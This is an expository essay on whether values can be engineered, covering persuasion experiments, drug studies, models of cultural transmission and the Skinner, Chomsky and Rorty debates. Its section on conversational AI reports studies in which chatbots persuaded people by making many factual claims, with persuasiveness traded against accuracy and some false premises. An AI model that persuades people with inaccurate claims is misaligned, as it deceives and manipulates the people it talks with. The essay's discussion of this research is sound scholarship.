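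*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles. Most tried to make people care more about others' welfare. Participants wrote essays in praise of kindness, imagined their own deaths or remembered a parent comforting them. In one of the few studies outside a laboratory, German teenagers watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and goes to live in the Alaskan wilderness. They then rated tradition and security lower and concern for all people and nature higher, by about half a standard deviation or a little less.

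Effects in the 25 experiments were mostly small to medium, and the participants were mostly female undergraduates. Only two experiments tested whether the changes lasted for weeks or months. In one, Israeli students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling a time when they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade others to be kind. Four weeks later, the effect on their concern for others was still about 0.4 standard deviations, but only 58 students took part. In the other, Japanese participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. They rated the values higher immediately afterwards, but after three months they still rated only three of them higher. Russo and colleagues therefore consider it unresolved whether such changes last. They also note that researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished.

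The largest effects in the review came from a Chinese experiment in which four people lived in a sealed space-station simulator for 180 days. Their concern for people close to them rose by about two standard deviations, while their concern for humanity and nature fell by almost as much. Russo and colleagues suggest that adapting to a new environment may be the most effective way to change values. That is plausible, but an experiment on four specially selected adults with no control group is very weak evidence for it.

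One group of experiments may help explain why values can change so easily in a laboratory. The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson suggested that most people hold values like helpfulness as truisms, which they have absorbed without needing to defend them. After listing reasons for and against such values, students rated the values differently. In later experiments, students who first practised answering objections to equality held on to it better after reading an essay against it. So a ruler who protects an official creed from all criticism may leave his subjects badly prepared to defend it when they hear the other side.

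A more recent review, *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), combined 35 studies that measured values at two or more points. It allows a rough comparison between deliberate interventions and ordinary life. Concern for others changed by an average of 0.51 standard deviations in six samples after interventions, and by 0.37 in eight samples where researchers recorded only the passing of time. The margins of error overlap, so some of the apparent effect of the interventions may be change that would have happened anyway. The studies also differed too much from one another for the averages to be reliable.

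### A radio serial in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a popular radio station urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. Ten years later, the Dutch organisation La Benevolencija began to use radio to discourage such violence. Its serial *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") told the story of two villages driven towards violence by a shortage of land, and of a young couple, one from each village, who spoke out against it.

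The American psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the serial *Musekeweya* in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). She randomly assigned 14 communities to hear either that serial or one about health. About 40 people in each community met monthly for a year to listen to the episodes.

The serial taught that ordinary people can stop violence by speaking up, and that marriage between groups helps keep the peace. At the end of the year, people who had listened to it were no more likely to believe these things themselves than people who had listened to the health program. But their ideas about norms had changed. They were more likely to say that people in their community should feel free to disagree openly, and less likely to say that parents should tell their children to marry within their own group.

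The two groups also behaved differently. When the researchers gave each community a cassette player and tapes to share, listeners to the health program tended to hand them to a local official. *Musekeweya* listeners argued more about what to do and were more willing to look after the equipment together, a considerable change in a country where people had learned to obey officials.

The experiment shows how a norm can change without a change in values. Suppose a Tutsi father hears his neighbours laugh and cry over the young couple on the radio. He may conclude that they would accept a mixed marriage, and so attend his daughter's wedding to a Hutu man. He may also come to think that the law should protect such couples. He could do both and still care as much as ever about having Tutsi grandchildren. If his neighbours turned against mixed marriages, he might well go back to opposing his daughter's.

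Because people listened in groups, Paluck could not separate the effect of the story from the effect of hearing neighbours react to it. In a later experiment in eastern Congo, she paired a similar serial with a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. They talked more, but became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

Norms can also be easier to shift among children than adults. Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow (2016) randomly chose half of 56 New Jersey middle schools to run an anti-bullying campaign designed by small groups of their pupils. Those schools recorded about 30 per cent fewer disciplinary cases of conflict between pupils that year than the control schools. The campaign worked better where the groups included more of the pupils who got the most attention from their peers. This suggests that pupils were following popular classmates, whether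 or not they had come to dislike bullying more.

### Conversations on the doorstep

After losing a vote on same-sex marriage in California in 2008, gay rights campaigners in Los Angeles developed a method now known as deep canvassing. The canvasser listens without criticising, asks about the voter's own life and tells a personal story in return. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study that reported large and lasting effects from such conversations. The following year David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that the study's data could not be genuine, and the journal retracted it.

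Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment in Miami, described in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spoke with voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, as a control, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, they asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, then to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. About 500 voters answered the door and took part. Those who had talked about transgender people felt warmer towards them than the control group did, and the difference was still there three months later. These voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination. An opposing television advertisement weakened that support, but only temporarily.

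Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman studied conversations with nearly 7,000 voters in seven parts of the United States. When canvassers talked about unauthorised immigrants and exchanged personal stories, voters' attitudes improved by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The effect lasted at least four months. Canvassers who gave only arguments had no effect.

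The Miami voters probably extended a value they already held rather than acquiring a new one. Most thought it wrong to humiliate people for being different, and the canvasser helped them apply this belief to a group they had left out. Chinese interrogators had also relied on values their prisoners already held, though their methods were far crueller. The change in the voters still matters, because moral outlooks differ a great deal in whom their rules protect. But a canvasser who wanted voters to admire cruelty would have had far fewer existing values to appeal to.

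### Videos in defence of democracy

Doorstep conversations are expensive, so a team led by the political scientist Anja Neundorf tried advertisements on Facebook (Neundorf, Finkel and colleagues, 2024, *Promoting Democratic Citizenship Online*). Between May and October 2023, the researchers randomly assigned people in 33 countries to watch one of four cheerful animated films, each about three minutes long. One film praised civil rights, another independent courts and parliaments, and a third the economic and social benefits of democracy. The control film was about space exploration.

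*Reclaiming democracy through online civic education*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives the results for over 40,000 participants. The table's last column shows the persuasion rate, which Cantoni and colleagues also calculated for the Chinese textbooks.

| Outcome | Control film (per cent) | Democracy films (per cent) | Persuasion rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
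| Thinks it important to live in a democracy | 81 | 85 | 21 |
| Understands democracy in liberal terms | 54 | 60 | 13 |
| Rejects all types of authoritarian rule | 38 | 44 | 10 |
| Takes an active part in politics | 34 | 36 | 3 |

The median rate for the Chinese textbooks, used over three years of politics lessons, was 8 per cent, about the same as for the three-minute animated film. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most participants answered the questions soon after watching the film, while many of the Chinese students had finished school years before. *Promoting democracy online*, a preprint about the 33-country experiment, reports that effects lasted up to ten days, but nobody knows how much would remain after four years.

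The participants were also recruited through Facebook advertisements and were not representative of their countries. Most already favoured democracy, so the films may have reminded them of their reasons for supporting it. The films about rights and institutions worked better than the one about prosperity, which suggests that people responded to democracy as good in itself as well as a way to become richer.

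The researchers also found that Turkish viewers became more critical of their government after watching a film about the freedoms people enjoy in a democracy. A film about repression, which made them angry and afraid, was less effective. In a separate trial before Turkey's 2023 election, Neundorf and colleagues placed advertisements for volunteer election monitors in randomly chosen districts. About 1,740 people signed up in those districts, compared with about 1,430 in the others. The advertisements changed behaviour, but probably by selecting people who already cared about honest elections.

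### Persuasion by conversational AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots as a tool for persuasion in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political questions with one of 19 language models, the programs behind chatbots, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. Control groups did not have a conversation.

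A typical conversation lasted under ten minutes. The version designed to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the first experiment, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

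A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that the AI systems it tested were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These experiments measured opinions and donations, not lasting values. Someone who turns against rent control because a chatbot told her it reduces the housing supply still wants what she wanted before, such as cheap homes. She has changed her belief about how to get them, and may change it back if the claim turns out to be false. A donation is more convincing evidence than a rating because it costs money, but people can give once out of pity without becoming more generous.

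Chatbots could have a greater effect on people who talk to them every day for years, which would be more like having a friend or teacher than a ten-minute conversation. These experiments provide no evidence about the effects of such long-term use.

### Drugs

Drugs could in principle change moral feelings without any message. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested this in *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010). About thirty healthy volunteers took a placebo, the antidepressant citalopram and another drug on separate days, without knowing which was which. Citalopram increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. After taking citalopram, volunteers were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man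 in front of a train. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the other player money.

Crockett and colleagues concluded that citalopram had made people more reluctant to cause harm. In a later experiment, published in 2015, people could give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. People on a placebo paid an average of about 44 pence to spare a stranger one shock, while those on citalopram paid about 73 pence. But those on citalopram also paid more to spare themselves, so the drug may have made pain seem worse rather than making them kinder.

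Both experiments used a single dose and measured its effects within hours. Millions of people take drugs of this type for months or years, and nobody has established that this changes their moral outlook.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once seemed even more promising. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* that men who had inhaled it trusted strangers with more money. Forty-five per cent handed over the maximum amount, compared with 21 per cent of those on a placebo. Newspapers began to call oxytocin the "moral molecule". Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues at the University of Louvain pooled their own published experiments, which had positive findings, with their unpublished ones. The overall effect was not reliably different from zero. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the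 trust experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect.

Psychedelic drugs are a better candidate for lasting change. Starting in the 1950s, the CIA gave people LSD, often without their knowledge, to look for a way to control minds. It apparently never found one. Researchers now give volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient in "magic mushrooms", in supervised sessions. Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported in 2011 that people who had a mystical experience in such a session scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. The increase was still detectable more than a year later.

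There is much less evidence about moral or political values. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) found that patients with severe depression felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views after taking psilocybin. But there were only seven patients, and they had begun to recover, which might itself have changed their views. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed several hundred people before and after psychedelic ceremonies. Many became less convinced that the world consists only of matter, and the change lasted at least six months. This belief is about what exists, not about morality or politics, and people who attend such ceremonies may already be inclined to doubt it.

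It is also hard to keep participants from knowing what they have taken, since those who hallucinate can tell it was not a placebo. They may then report the change they expected. The direction of change is uncertain as well. In *Right-Wing Psychedelia* (2021), Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot collected cases of fascists and other authoritarians who had taken psychedelics and kept their politics. If the drugs loosen people's convictions, the views they adopt instead may depend on the therapist, the music and the company.

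### Longer treatments and children

One advantage of experiments is that others can repeat them. The early claims about oxytocin lasted about ten years before larger trials undermined them. Historical cases can't be tested this way. No one can rerun the building of Magnitogorsk, with a control city for comparison, to check whether its welders would again learn to call themselves builders of socialism.

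But experiments have mostly tested weak treatments. A typical experimenter has an hour, while a planner who controlled a country would have years and could also control what people heard from everyone else. Experimenters had no such control over Paluck's listeners, who met once a month, or the Miami voters, who went back to their families as soon as the canvasser left.

Armies can control people's daily lives more fully than most experimenters can. *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (2021), by Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth, reports an experiment in which the Norwegian army randomly assigned some male recruits to share a room and a squad with women during eight weeks of basic training. These men became 14 percentage points more likely to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex teams, and 8 points more likely to think that couples should share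 housework equally. The effects had faded six months later, after the recruits had moved to other units, so even living with the treatment day and night may change attitudes only while it continues.

Children are the most important gap in the experimental evidence, since schools and parents reach them when they are most open to influence. Researchers can sometimes use admission lotteries to study the effects of years of schooling. Democracy Prep, a group of American schools whose stated purpose includes preparing active citizens, used a lottery because it had more applicants than places. Brian Gill and colleagues (2020) traced the applicants into adulthood and estimated that attending the schools raised the share who voted by about 12 percentage points, a large effect. But only families who wanted such a school had entered the lottery, and the schools may have taught pupils how to register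 and vote without making them care more about democracy.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian orphanages either to foster families or to continued institutional care. The foster children did better on measures of intelligence and attachment to their caregivers. The researchers could justify random assignment because Romania had almost no foster care and they expected fostering to help. Nobody could justify randomly choosing children for a state to raise without a wish for liberty, so no experiment will directly test Orwell's worry that this could be done.

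## Mathematical models of how values spread and drift

A mathematical model can show what would happen to a value over ten generations, longer than any experimenter could follow it, under stated assumptions about who learns from whom. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman developed such models in a 1981 book, borrowing equations from genetics. In 1985 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added learners who prefer to copy the majority or prestigious people.

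### Copying at random

Values can change even if nobody prefers one to another. Suppose each generation has N learners, and each copies one randomly chosen member of the generation before. If a share p of that generation ranks loyalty above honesty, each learner has a probability p of doing the same. The number of learners who do so varies around Np, with a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing the number by N to get a share divides the variance by N², so the variance of the new share is

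p(1 − p)/N.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly the size of a typical change. If half the people rank loyalty first, that share typically changes in one generation by about 5 percentage points among 100 people, but by only about 0.05 points among a million.

Biologists call this random drift. Each generation copies the previous one, so the changes accumulate until one of the two rankings disappears. Starting from an even split, this takes about 1.4N generations on average, where N is the population size. For a million people and 25-year generations, that is about 35 million years. Random drift is therefore a very weak cause of value change in a large population, and it can't explain why Australian opinion on divorce moved so far in forty years.

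Drift becomes much faster if everyone copies the same few people. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) showed in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* that if only R people in each generation serve as role models, the population drifts as if it had R members. If a million people all copied the same 100 celebrities, the share holding each of the two rankings would typically shift by 5 percentage points in a generation. With ten celebrities, it would shift by 16 points, and one ranking would disappear in about 14 generations, or 350 years. Tight local networks can slow drift, because a rare custom survives in a cluster of people who mostly copy one another.

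Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, worked out the extreme case of a single teacher. In a community of 125 people who copy at random, one person's new idea has a 1 in 125 chance of eventually taking over, and takes 124 generations on average if it does. If every newcomer instead copies the same teacher until the teacher dies, the teacher's own new idea has a slightly better than even chance of taking over and takes about six generations, while anyone else's has a 1 in 250 chance. The teacher's higher chance offsets everyone else's lower chance, so the community replaces its customs no faster in the long run unless teachers have more new ideas than other people do.

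A ruler who makes himself the only teacher can spread his values quickly, but his successor can replace them just as quickly. Conformity would protect them better, because a lone innovator had practically no chance of changing the community when each newcomer in the same model looked at four people and nearly always followed the majority. Aoki and colleagues warn that their assumptions are extreme and that the figures are only good for comparing ways of learning.

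Random copying seems to describe some customs. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, found that it could reproduce the distribution of American first names, in which a few names are far more common than most. It also fitted patent citations and the decoration of Neolithic pots from western Germany. But other processes can produce the same distributions. Kandler and Shennan (2013) followed changes in early Neolithic pottery and concluded that random drift did not describe them adequately. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, point out that the names that catch on fastest also go out of fashion fastest, which wouldn't happen if parents copied at random.

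Billiard and Alvergne also question the assumption that a whole generation learns once, at the same time, and then replaces its elders. Biologists chose it because it suits annual plants and fruit flies, but people keep learning for decades, and pupils influence their teachers. Random copying probably describes moral values less well than first names, since parents may be happy with either Emma or Emily but usually care whether their child is honest. Even where random copying is a fair description, Deffner and colleagues knew of no method for estimating how many people a society effectively copies from.

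### Families against the state

The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, built a model around parents who want their children to share their values. A society has two traits, say a minority religion and a majority one, and each parent has one child. Parents succeed in passing on their own trait with probability d. If they fail, the child copies a random adult, who has the parents' trait with probability q, its share of the population. So the child ends up with the parents' trait with probability

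d + (1 − d)q.

Let q now be the minority's share, d₁ the minority parents' effort (their chance of direct success) and d₂ the majority parents' effort. In the next generation, minority families supply q[d₁ + (1 − d₁)q] of the people with the minority trait, and majority families supply (1 − q)(1 − d₂)q. Adding these and subtracting the old share gives

change in q = q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂).

Suppose the minority makes up 0.20 of the population and its effort is 0.5, while the majority's is 0.1. The minority's share grows by 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.064, to 0.264.

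Suppose this model also includes a state that supplies half of all influence outside the home, through schools and broadcasting, and always promotes the majority trait. A child whose parents fail to pass on their own trait now picks up the minority trait with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. Minority-trait children from minority families make up 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11 of the next generation, and those from majority families add 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072. The minority therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.182. But if minority parents respond by raising their effort from 0.5 to 0.7, their families contribute 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.146, and the minority instead grows to 0.218.

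The table shows how much effort minority parents need to hold their share at 0.20, if majority parents stay at 0.1.

| State's share of outside influence | Effort that keeps the minority at 0.20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A quarter | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters | 0.81 |
| All | 1.00 |

A state that controls every influence outside the home will therefore eventually eliminate a minority's values, unless parents always succeed in passing them on. With a parental effort of 0.7, meaning that parents succeed with 70% of their children, the minority would lose 30% of its members each generation. A state can also reduce parents' effort directly by taking their children away, as Canada did when it sent Indigenous children to residential schools.

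### Why parents push back

So far the model assumes that each group's parents put a fixed effort into passing on their values, which leads to an implausible result. Whichever group tries harder eventually absorbs the other, and *Cultural Transmission* (2020) notes that small minorities should assimilate fastest, although many have lasted for centuries. Bisin and Verdier's main contribution was to let parents choose how much effort to make. Parents in a large majority can make less effort because their child will probably pick up their values from the neighbours, which minority parents can't count on.

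Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a simple formula for the case in which the cost of effort rises with its square. Parents choose

d = (1 − their trait's share) × V,

where V measures how much they would mind having a child with the other trait. The efforts of 0.5 and 0.1 in the example imply a V of 0.625 for the minority and 0.5 for the majority. As the minority grows, its parents relax and majority parents try harder, until both make the same effort. The minority's share then settles at 0.625/(0.625 + 0.5), or about 0.56, and both traits survive.

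The same formula gives the parents' response to the state. Their effort depends on the chance that a child will pick up their trait outside the home. When the state takes over half of outside influence, this chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for minority families, so they raise their effort from 0.5 to 0.56. For majority families it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so they cut their effort from 0.1 to 0.05. These responses offset nearly all of the state's effect but don't reverse it, and the minority's share falls only from 0.20 to 0.197 in the next generation.

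For a full backlash in this model, with an effort of 0.7, minority parents would also have to care more than before about losing their children to the majority, with a V of about 0.78. An attack on their culture may well have this effect, which could explain why German-American children became more attached to German identity after some states banned German from their schools.

The state can still limit or eliminate the minority, though slowly. If it keeps supplying half of outside influence and V doesn't change, the minority eventually settles at about 0.18 of the population instead of growing to 0.56. If the state supplies more than 0.625 of outside influence, the minority dies out. That threshold equals the minority's V, which is the effort its parents make when their children cannot learn the trait from anyone else.

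Another version of Bisin and Verdier's model has a left, a centre and a right. If people on the left mind having a right-wing child at least twice as much as a centrist one, and people on the right feel the same way about having a left-wing child, moderates disappear, because they are less worried about how their children will turn out and make less effort to pass on their views. In *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000), parents also consider how the next generation will vote. Their expectations affect how they raise their children, which can make those expectations come true. The same starting point can therefore lead to several different outcomes, which would make it harder for a planner to predict the result of an intervention.

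Researchers have measured parts of the model. In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues reported a survey of Stanford students, their parents and their friends, in which religion and politics were among the traits that students shared most closely with their parents. In 2004 Bisin, Verdier and Giorgio Topa used data on marriage and upbringing to estimate how strongly American religious groups wanted to keep their children in their own faith, and found that the preference was strong. Bisin and Verdier review more such estimates in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*.

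However, the twin studies suggest that children may resemble their parents because they inherited a temperament from them, so an estimate of d based on that resemblance is probably too high. The state's share of outside influence is even harder to estimate, because a pupil who spends six hours a day in class may still learn more about what to admire from a cousin.

### Why change may have a direction

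In both models, learners copy accurately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1980s that they usually don't. A child who hears a rule reconstructs it from a few examples, and her mistakes tend to go the same way as other children's, towards versions that people find easy to remember or believe. Sperber calls these versions attractors. A custom can therefore change in a predictable direction even if nobody is trying to change it.

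The effect can be small in each generation and still undo a planned change in values. Suppose a government gets everyone to accept that children should report disloyal parents to the police. In each later generation, 10 per cent of the children taught by someone who holds this rule come to put their parents first instead, while only 2 per cent of the other children come to accept the rule. Without further pressure, the share who accept it falls to 90 per cent after one generation and about 40 per cent after ten, and eventually settles at 17 per cent. This final share depends only on the two rates of switching, so it would be the same if the government had convinced nobody.

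These error rates are invented, but there is some evidence for attraction in norms. The philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) checked which rules from a manual of manners that Erasmus wrote for boys in 1530 had survived. Rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving spit or mucus, had survived more often than other rules. Table manners are very different from political loyalty, though, and few researchers have tried to measure attraction for moral values.

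*Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) proposed another reason that opinion might move in a particular direction, based on the kinds of argument people accept. The model starts from the finding that American liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity about as much weight as those two. Appeals to fairness can therefore persuade both groups, but appeals to authority mostly persuade conservatives.

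Suppose 30 of every 100 liberals and 30 of every 100 conservatives support same-sex marriage, and each person hears an argument from someone chosen at random. About 21 of the 70 conservative opponents will hear an argument in favour, and 21 of the 30 conservative supporters will hear one against. If the same proportion of each group change their minds, conservative support stays at 30%. Twenty-one liberal opponents also hear an argument in favour, and some of them change their minds. But the 21 liberal supporters who hear an argument against ignore it because it appeals to purity or authority, so liberal support grows. In the next round, conservatives hear more arguments in favour, so their support begins to grow too.

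Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues drew three predictions from the model:

- opinions with better support from harm and fairness arguments will be more popular among liberals;
- those opinions will gain ground over time among both liberals and conservatives;
- the better the support, the faster they will gain.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the model's three predictions held with high accuracy across 74 issues in 44 years of American polls. Support for gay rights grew quickly because the main arguments against it appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly, because people on both sides can point to harm.

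The team has also tested some of the model's assumptions. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found that people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel largely agreed about which arguments support which opinions. For *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to a summary from their institute, the Institute for Futures Studies (*Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*), arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives.

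If arguments drive the change, people who discuss politics often should hold more liberal opinions. In two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found this pattern among liberals but hardly at all among conservatives. Even among liberals, those who enjoy discussing politics may have been more liberal to begin with.

The model also fits the United States better than the rest of the world. In Pakistan, for example, people came to put more weight on obedience in children. Strimling told Nautilus that arguments can move opinion only if people are discussing the question, so a government that bans discussion might block the trend. But a ban doesn't explain why support for same-sex marriage fell after 2022 among American Republicans, who were free to discuss it.

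In this model, people's opinions on particular issues change, but their values don't. Liberals care about harm and fairness throughout, and conservatives keep all their concerns. The model doesn't explain why some people care less about purity and authority, which a planner would need to know to change the values themselves.

### Hanson on cultures that no longer die

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that values have lost an important source of correction. His argument, which a listener to one of his talks laid out in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, compares cultures to species. It goes roughly like this:

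1. Cultures have stayed adapted to their surroundings mainly because badly adapted ones died out or gave way to others.
2. This kind of selection needs many different cultures, and some of them have to fail.
3. In the last few centuries, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and their elites increasingly share a single culture.
4. Wealth, peace and medicine now keep nearly every culture alive.
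5. Meanwhile values change quickly within cultures, often because activists push for changes that have little to do with survival.
6. So modern cultures are probably becoming less well adapted.

Hanson calls this cultural drift, a term he uses for any change that selection doesn't keep in check, whether it comes from random copying or has a clear direction. His main example is the fall in birth rates. In *Our Big Oops* he considers what would happen if small groups that double in number every generation or so took over the world, as he thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire. They would then become rich and peaceful too, and start to drift.

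*Abstraction Worsens Drift* makes an argument similar to the mathematics of role models. Children infer abstract values from examples, and they make mistakes. If they all learned from different people, the mistakes would largely cancel out. But millions now learn from the same films, songs and historical events, so they may all make the same mistake.

One reply is that much of the change isn't drift in any useful sense, because couples have fewer children for reasons they can explain, such as wanting a career or a better education for the children they have. What suits each couple may still be bad for the group, but this is an ordinary conflict of interest, which governments have some ways of handling. Boyd and Richerson offered a more specific account in 1985. Teachers and other prestigious people often reach their positions by delaying having children, so those who copy them tend to have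 small families too.

Other critics say that modern societies have mostly dropped norms that made no sense, and that a norm isn't good just because it helps a group to multiply. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something has to care about adaptation. This is true of biological lineages, but values can also pass to other people's children. Benedictine monks have passed on their values this way for about fifteen centuries without having children of their own, though they depend on other people continuing to have them.

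It is also unclear how well selection between cultures worked in the past. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected reports of how often small groups in New Guinea died out or broke up, and found rates between about 2 and 31 per cent per generation. They calculated that even at these rates, a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Groups can copy a successful neighbour much faster, and countries still do. If the New Guinea figures are typical, the death of whole cultures was always too slow to correct a change that took only a few decades. Hanson may then be right that it won't correct modern values, but wrong that it used to work well.

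## Philosophical arguments about human nature and manufactured values

In most models of how values spread, a child can pick up any value she encounters. If that is wrong, anyone trying to engineer values will face resistance from human nature as well as from rival teachers. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated whether children are this malleable. They also disagree about what makes manufactured values worse than those of an ordinary upbringing, and about whether the variety of moral outlooks is a reason to think none is correct.

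### Skinner's technology of behaviour

Perhaps the boldest modern case for near-unlimited plasticity came from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. Skinner had trained pigeons and rats by rewarding particular movements, and he thought the same principles governed people. He called a consequence a reinforcer if it makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food reinforces the behaviour of a hungry rat, and money reinforces human behaviour because people can exchange it for other things they want. Skinner believed that a person's genes and history of reinforcement fully explain what she does, so there is no need to mention her character, purposes or feelings. His case for control went roughly like this:

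1. What people do depends on their genes and on the past consequences of their behaviour.
2. Their surroundings supply those consequences, whether or not anyone has arranged them.
3. So leaving people alone doesn't free them, but hands control to whatever else is around them.
4. So we should arrange the surroundings deliberately, with rewards rather than punishments, to help our culture survive.

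The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, argued that Skinner's theory is false if its terms have their laboratory meaning and empty if they don't. In the laboratory, a reinforcer follows the behaviour it strengthens. But Skinner also translated "you should read *David Copperfield*" as "you will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". This seems to mean only that you will enjoy the book, and people already knew, without experiments on pigeons, that they do things they enjoy.

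Chomsky's best example was persuasion, which Skinner described as pointing to things that people associate with good consequences. Chomsky replied that an argument would then work just as well with its steps in random order. A rational listener notices whether the conclusion follows, so her response depends partly on how good the reasons are. A planner can still give her false premises, as some chatbots in the British persuasion experiments apparently did.

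Skinner wrote that we change what people say, not their opinions. Chomsky pointed out that, taken literally, this would mean a torturer who forced a man to keep repeating that the earth stands still had changed the man's opinion. Skinner's terms make it hard to distinguish compliance from internalisation. The American prisoners in Korea who signed petitions and the Jesuit who left a Chinese prison as a convinced communist had all said what their captors wanted, but only the Jesuit went on believing it.

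Rewards can even hinder internalisation. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no promise. Psychologists still disagree about how common this effect is.

Chomsky also objected to Skinner's standard for designing a culture. Skinner wanted to avoid punishment, but a state can control people without punishing anyone by reserving good jobs for those who repeat approved opinions. It could also build a concentration camp so frightening that everyone behaved well and the guards never had to use it. Valuing a culture's survival doesn't rule this out, since a thousand-year Reich would meet that standard. Chomsky argued that Skinner's principles gave no reason to object to such a state,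 though he did not think Skinner wanted one.

Chomsky gave good reasons to doubt that Skinner had a technology of control, but he didn't show that nobody could develop one or that human nature resists control. He suggested that people may have an inborn inclination towards free, creative work, but said that science understood virtually nothing about human freedom.

### What O'Brien needs from Winston

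In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the torturer O'Brien tells his prisoner, Winston Smith, that the Party creates human nature. He holds up four fingers and hurts Winston until Winston can see five.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that a person like O'Brien was possible. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argued that socialisation goes "all the way down", so people have no shared inner core that would make them reject cruelty. IAI's article *Why giving up Truth could save democracy* explains that Rorty considered human nature a fiction and pictured selves as "centerless webs" that keep weaving in new experiences. He made an exception for pain, which people share with animals and can feel without any education. Rorty was a liberal who thought cruelty was the worst thing people do, but he believed that Europeans had come to value kindness through a series of accidents,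 and that other accidents could produce a world ruled by O'Briens.

Rorty thought it made no difference to the story of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that two and two really are four. In his reading, O'Brien breaks Winston by making him deny something he believes, so that his beliefs no longer fit together and he can't justify himself to himself. If believing some truth would have broken Winston, O'Brien could have used that just as well.

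The philosopher James Conant, in *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth*, replied that O'Brien wants more than to break Winston. He wants Winston to believe whatever the Party needs him to believe. Winston can check some things for himself, such as the number of fingers in front of him, and this makes him dangerous. Suppose the Party gave him three rules:

1. Believe what your senses and memory tell you.
2. Believe whatever the Party tells you.
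3. If these conflict, believe the Party.

These rules would not be enough, because Winston would know whenever he overruled his eyes. The Party wants him to see five fingers and to believe there are five for that reason. He has to use his eyes in the ordinary way, never reach a conclusion the Party dislikes, and forget each adjustment he makes to avoid one. Conant concluded that these demands are incoherent, and that Party members can live with them only through constant self-deception, which Orwell called doublethink.

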